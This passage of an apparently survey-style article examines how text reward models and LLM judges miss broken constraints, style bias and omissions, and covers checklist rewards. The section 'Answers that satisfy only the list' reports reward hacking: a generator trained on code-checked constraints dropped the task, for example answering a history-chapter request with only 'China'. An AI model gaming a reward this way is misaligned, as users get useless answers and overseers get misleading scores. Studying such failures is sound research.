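| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 98.4 | 66.3 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | 96.4 | 50.0 |
| URM-LLaMa-3.1-8B | 97.6 | 45.0 |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B-v0.2 | 91.7 | 37.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, prompted as a judge | 80.5 | 61.9 |

All four reward models reliably reject off-topic answers but are far worse at rejecting answers that break a constraint. Giving the constraint too little weight explains at most part of this gap. Language models process text in pieces of words, so even a model that gives the instruction full weight has difficulty detecting a forbidden letter.

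A newer test, *IF-RewardBench* (Wen, Niu and colleagues, 2026), covers a wider range of constraints. It contains 842 instructions with more than five constraints each on average, each with up to eight answers from a single language model. People or scripts checked every constraint. One answer counts as better than another only if it satisfies every constraint the other does and at least one more. The researchers then discarded pairs in which the answers differed noticeably in style or writing quality.

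They used Kendall's correlation to measure how well each scorer ranks the answers. It is 1 for a perfect ranking and 0 for an unrelated one. If there are no ties, a scorer with a correlation of $\tau$ orders a fraction $(1+\tau)/2$ of the pairs correctly.

| Scorer, judging whole answers | Kendall correlation | Pairs in the right order (approx.) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.513 | 76% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.288 | 64% |
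| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 0.133 | 57% |
| Qwen-3-32B | 0.129 | 56% |
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 0.054 | 53% |

The Skywork model had the highest correlation of any dedicated reward model, but it was only a little better than guessing. Differences in polish can't explain this, because the researchers had removed most of them. Its score changes too little, or in the wrong direction, when an answer breaks a constraint. PickScore's agreement with GenEval 2 on images was also between 50% and 60%.

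The cause may differ for text, however. In images, preference tuning made VLMs worse at composition. In text, a tuned reward model with 8 billion parameters does about as well as an ordinary model with 32 billion and better than one with 70 billion. The comparison is loose, because the ordinary models compared answers two at a time while the reward model scored them one at a time, but it gives no sign that tuning caused the gaps. Language models of this size may never have been good at checking several constraints at once.

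The Skywork model's correlation drops to 0.039 when the instruction includes a system prompt, which is a set of standing rules that comes before the conversation. This looks like the neglect of peripheral content in long image prompts. But the correlation is higher for conversations with several turns (0.205) than for single requests (0.153), so distance alone doesn't explain the drop.

Counting is less of a special weakness in text than in images. When Wen and colleagues had general language models check a list of constraints, the models did better on numbers and formats than on style or on constraints that depend on a social situation. Code can also count words or paragraphs exactly, while a detector has to find the objects in an image before it can count them.

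### Small errors in polished answers

*RM-Bench* (2024) introduced the standard test of whether polish outweighs a small mistake. As *AdaJudge* (2026) describes it, the benchmark has about 1,330 cases, each with a prompt, a correct answer and an answer with a subtle fault in its content. Both answers exist in a concise version, a detailed one and a detailed one with markdown formatting. Comparing each correct version with each faulty one gives nine pairs:

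- In three "easy" pairs, the correct answer has the more elaborate style.
- In three "normal" pairs, both have the same style.
- In three "hard" pairs, the faulty answer has the more elaborate style.

*RM-Bench* tested nearly 40 reward models in 2024, and even the best struggled to beat guessing when style favoured the wrong answer.

The three accuracies make it possible to separate the effects of correctness and style. Suppose that correctness raises the difference between the two scores by $d$, that an elaborate style raises it by $s$ on average, and that everything else adds normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 1. Then

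$$\text{normal} = \Phi(d), \qquad \text{easy} = \Phi(d+s), \qquad \text{hard} = \Phi(d-s),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. The normal accuracy gives $d$, and the gap between easy and hard gives $s$. The accuracies below come from *Patterning in Practice* (2026), which also tests a way of making reward models less biased.

| Reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard | $d$ (correctness) | $s$ (style) |
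|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B-v0.2 | 88.9 | 71.9 | 42.1 | 0.58 | 0.71 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | 91.9 | 85.7 | 70.1 | 1.07 | 0.44 |
| Gemma 2 9B, ordinary training | 87.6 | 70.6 | 42.4 | 0.54 | 0.67 |
| Gemma 2 9B, debiased | 82.0 | 71.2 | 52.6 | 0.56 | 0.43 |

In the older Skywork model, style counted for more than correctness, and in the newer one it counts for less than half as much. The debiased model improved by 10.2 points on hard pairs almost entirely because style had less influence, and it became hardly any better at detecting errors. A developer who saw only the accuracy on hard pairs might conclude that error detection had improved.

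The latest results are much higher. *Skill-RM* (2026) lists an average of 92.8% over the three settings for Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, so its hard accuracy is at least 78.4% even if it makes no mistakes in the other two settings. At least on this benchmark, style no longer routinely outweighs a small error for the best text reward models. But the progress doesn't extend to every kind of requirement, since the same model ordered only about 57% of the pairs in *IF-RewardBench* correctly.

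To make reward models depend more on the prompt, Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition*, propose training a decoder to reconstruct a representation of the prompt's intent from the answer alone. An answer that could follow almost any prompt should give a poor reconstruction, and they use the error as an additional signal when training the reward model. Like shared-image pairs, this favours the prompt-dependent part of the score. Accuracy on the original RewardBench rose from 83.22% to 86.83%, but that average doesn't show whether the reward models became better at detecting broken constraints.

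### Missing content

Creating an omission to use as a test error is harder than it sounds, because a real text may state the same fact in more than one place. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) tried to remove facts from notes on medical consultations. Of the facts they mapped, 32% appeared in more than one place, and only 71 of their 126 attempts to remove every trace of a fact passed their checks.

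Their finished benchmark has 500 pairs of notes that differ by one error. In 298 pairs, the flawed note lacks a fact from the consultation, and in the other 202 it contains an added or altered one. A language model judge reads the transcript and scores both notes. Across eight versions of the judge, the flawed note got the lower score in 79% to 94% of the pairs with added or altered content, but in only 50% to 63% of those with an omission. Omission detection remained unusable with different wording, voting among several judgements or automatic prompt optimization.

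*AbsenceBench* (2025) found the same asymmetry in language models outside medicine. The models were given both the original and an edited version of a poem, number sequence or code change, and had to identify what was missing. A simple program could solve the task, yet according to Fox and colleagues' summary, the models' performance was on average 56.9% lower for omissions than for insertions. Newer models may do better on such plain deletions, but according to *AbsenceBench*, solving them wouldn't prove that a model handles omissions well in realistic texts.

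The parallel with images fails most clearly here. Image reward models caught missing objects more often than most other errors, probably because the prompt includes the object's name and the scorer can look for that word. A consultation transcript contains hundreds of facts, with no indication of which belong in the note. A very long image prompt is a better comparison, but there is little evidence on how reward models handle those.

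Listing what should be present also helps with text. Fox and colleagues had a model list the facts in the transcript and then check each one against the note. One version of this procedure flagged 24.6% of the notes with omissions and 2.7% of the complete ones. Another version, which used a single prompt, flagged 36.9% and 6.2%, respectively. Both still missed most omissions. In a separate study, physicians caught omissions about as often as other objective errors, so the weakness seems to come more from the models than from the task.

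All these tests used general language models instructed to find faults, so they don't measure how far a dedicated reward model's score falls when an answer leaves something out. Length bias would make such a model penalize omissions somewhat, because deleting a fact also shortens the answer, but replacing the fact with filler would remove that penalty.

### What text generators leave out

The evidence that these weaknesses carry over to generators is less direct for text than for images. No experiment in this section is comparable to Su and colleagues' RL runs with and without shared-image pairs.

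Benchmark scores predict fairly well how good a judge is at selecting answers, but they predict RL results less reliably. Wen and colleagues had 15 judges pick the best of eight answers to each of 300 new instructions, and people checked which constraints the chosen answers met. Judges that ranked answers well on *IF-RewardBench* generally picked answers that met more constraints, and the correlation was stronger than for older benchmarks. In RL, Malik and colleagues found that a reward model built on a different family of language model than the generator can make training results much worse, even if it has a high benchmark score.

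The best-documented effect of training text generators on preference rewards is longer answers. In their review of earlier work, Xu and colleagues cite a strong correlation between reward and length and a tendency for answers to grow after RL. The extra length corresponds to the over-saturated colours of image generators, but unlike saturation, it can also help meet the prompt's requirements, since a longer answer has room for more of them.

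*LIFT* (Goldstein, Belfer and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 language models on requests for a document, with up to 80 constraints per request. The constraints covered content, language, format and the use of certain words. GPT-5.5 averaged 0.96 out of 1 when each constraint applied to one section, but 0.71 when the constraints applied to the whole document, even though there were far fewer of them.

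Smaller language models resemble image generators on long prompts. In short documents, GPT-5 nano's score fell from 0.71 with few constraints to 0.47 with the most. When constraints were added to other sections, its score also fell on sections whose constraints hadn't changed, by about 5.5% for each increase in density, compared with 0.4% for Kimi K3. These results show what language models leave out, but not how much of it comes from the rewards used in training.

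### Rewards for spans and checklists

Fine-Grained RLHF, a method from 2023, replaced the single score for an answer with scores for its parts. Annotators marked the spans of long answers that were irrelevant, repetitive or false, and noted missing information. Separate reward models then learned to score short phrases for relevance, sentences for factual errors, and the whole answer for completeness. If reward model $k$ has weight $w_k$ and gives segment $j$ a score of $R_k(x,y,j)$, the generator receives

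$$w_k\, R_k(x, y, j)$$

at the end of that segment. With a false date in the third of five sentences, a single score at the end only indicates that something went wrong. A sentence-level penalty arrives at the third sentence. Completeness kept a score for the whole answer because missing information has no span, just as a missing plate has no place in the heatmaps for images.

Checklists fill that gap by naming what the answer should contain. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) describes the usual reward as a weighted sum of scores for separate criteria, as in *AutoRubric-T2I*. Early methods such as Constitutional AI (2022) applied one set of principles to every prompt, but many methods from 2025 and 2026 write new criteria for each one, as some rubric rewards for images do. RaR (Rubrics as Rewards) uses the criteria as a reward for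 GRPO, while RLCF (Reinforcement Learning from Checklist Feedback) uses them to train on preferences with DPO.

Wen and colleagues' results show that a checklist can help. GLM-4.6's correlation with the correct ranking rose from 0.270 when it compared whole answers to 0.422 when it checked the constraints one at a time. The correlation rose from 0.129 to 0.285 for Qwen-3-32B and from 0.513 to 0.572 for Gemini 3 Flash. Human annotators, who also worked from the list, reached 0.755. However, people had corrected these checklists by hand, so an uncorrected list from a language model may help less.

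### A worked checklist

One of Goldstein and colleagues' tasks asks for a document about the Ice Hockey World Championships. Its section on history has four constraints, which the table applies to two invented answers. One is a good account of the history, but in English. The other is German filler that contains "tournament" three times and no facts. (The software that writes the tasks doesn't check whether constraints fit together, so this one asks for an English word in a German text.)

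| Constraint on the history section | Checked by | Good history in English | German filler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discusses the significance of the championships | Language model | 1 | 0 |
| Traces their origins | Language model | 1 | 0 |
| Contains "tournament" at least three times | Code | 1 | 1 |
| Is in German | Code | 0 | 1 |
| Average | | 0.75 | 0.50 |

The outline counts for 10% of the reward and all the other constraints together for 90%. If the task had only this section and both answers followed the outline, the good history would score $0.1 + 0.9 \times 0.75 = 0.775$ and the filler $0.1 + 0.9 \times 0.5 = 0.55$.

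IFTrain, a public training set from 2025, includes only constraints that code can check. An answer gets a reward of 1 if it satisfies every listed constraint and 1/256 otherwise. Under that rule, the filler would get 1 and the good history would get 1/256.

In this example, the filler gets more than half of the reward from Goldstein and colleagues' method, although they write that an answer meeting only the formatting constraints scores close to zero. More importantly, a generator can still gain 0.45 under their reward by writing about ice hockey, while under the IFTrain rule it has nothing left to gain.

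They trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on each dataset. The table gives the scores after 180 steps, multiplied by 100.

| Benchmark | Untrained | IFTrain | LIFT-Train |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 71.2 | 76.4 | 72.3 |
| IFBench | 27.0 | 43.0 | 27.8 |
| LIFT-Bench | 42.3 | 45.1 | 82.2 |
| AdvancedIF | 39.2 | 37.4 | 40.1 |
| ComplexBench | 32.4 | 31.6 | 32.7 |

LIFT-Train's large gains are all on benchmarks that resemble the training data. On the independent tests, AdvancedIF and ComplexBench, it gained less than one point, which is too little to show that its checklists made the generator better at following instructions in general.

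The language model that supplied the reward also passes many answers that should fail. Of 78 answers that people had marked as failing a content constraint, it passed 45 when given only the relevant section and 68 when given the full request and the whole document. Judging one section at a time therefore helps, much as scoring one sentence at a time does for images, but it still leaves many failures unpenalized.

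### Answers that satisfy only the list

Training on IFTrain's reward made answers collapse in length, which the benchmark scores alone would not show. On held-out prompts, the median answer shrank from 114 words to 28.5 by step 180, when the reward had already reached its maximum, and to 18 by step 390. Over the same period, the median answer from the generator trained on LIFT-Train stayed between 389 and 533.5 words.

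Many of the short answers no longer addressed the prompt. Asked for a chapter of an alternate history of China's 1911 revolution with no word used more than four times, the generator wrote only "China" and got the full reward. When another prompt required it to say how many whole-number solutions an equation has, in an answer with quotation marks nested at least three deep, it wrote a long string of nested quotation marks around ascending numbers. By step 390, 38% of the answers had fewer than 30 words and a reward of at least 0.8.

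Preference scores can reward a good-looking answer that breaks a constraint. Here the opposite happened, and the generator kept the constraints but dropped the task. A long answer has more chances to break a constraint, so the task and the constraints compete, and the omitted-attribute theorem predicts a loss in this kind of conflict.

By step 180, the generator's IFBench score had risen 16 points. IFBench checks the same kind of constraint as the reward, and neither measures whether the answer is relevant.

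Two things limit the comparison between the datasets. Their prompts cover different topics, although a version of LIFT-Train with prompts in IFTrain's format and the content checks still in place didn't collapse either. IFTrain's developers had also seen answers get worse and added a reward model that scores general quality. Goldstein and colleagues trained on the constraint checks alone, so their run shows the effect of such a reward without that safeguard.

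### Gaps in the checklist itself

Adding content items protects only the content that someone listed. In *Judging Is Not Enumerating*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied language models that write answer keys and test suites for other systems. The models were fairly good at judging whether code was correct, with F1 scores of 0.74 to 0.90. But the test suites they wrote accepted only 19% to 42% of correct solutions, because the models invented requirements that the task didn't contain. In answer keys, the most common error was leaving out acceptable answers.

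An answer key that omits an acceptable answer makes the reward too strict, while a checklist that omits a requirement makes it too lenient and lets the generator neglect that requirement. Both kinds of gap are hard to find afterwards because a reviewer has no written item to challenge. The models that Chen and colleagues tested caught wrongly added items six to seven times as often as missing ones. A language model asked to review a checklist is therefore more likely to remove a needless item than to add a missing one.
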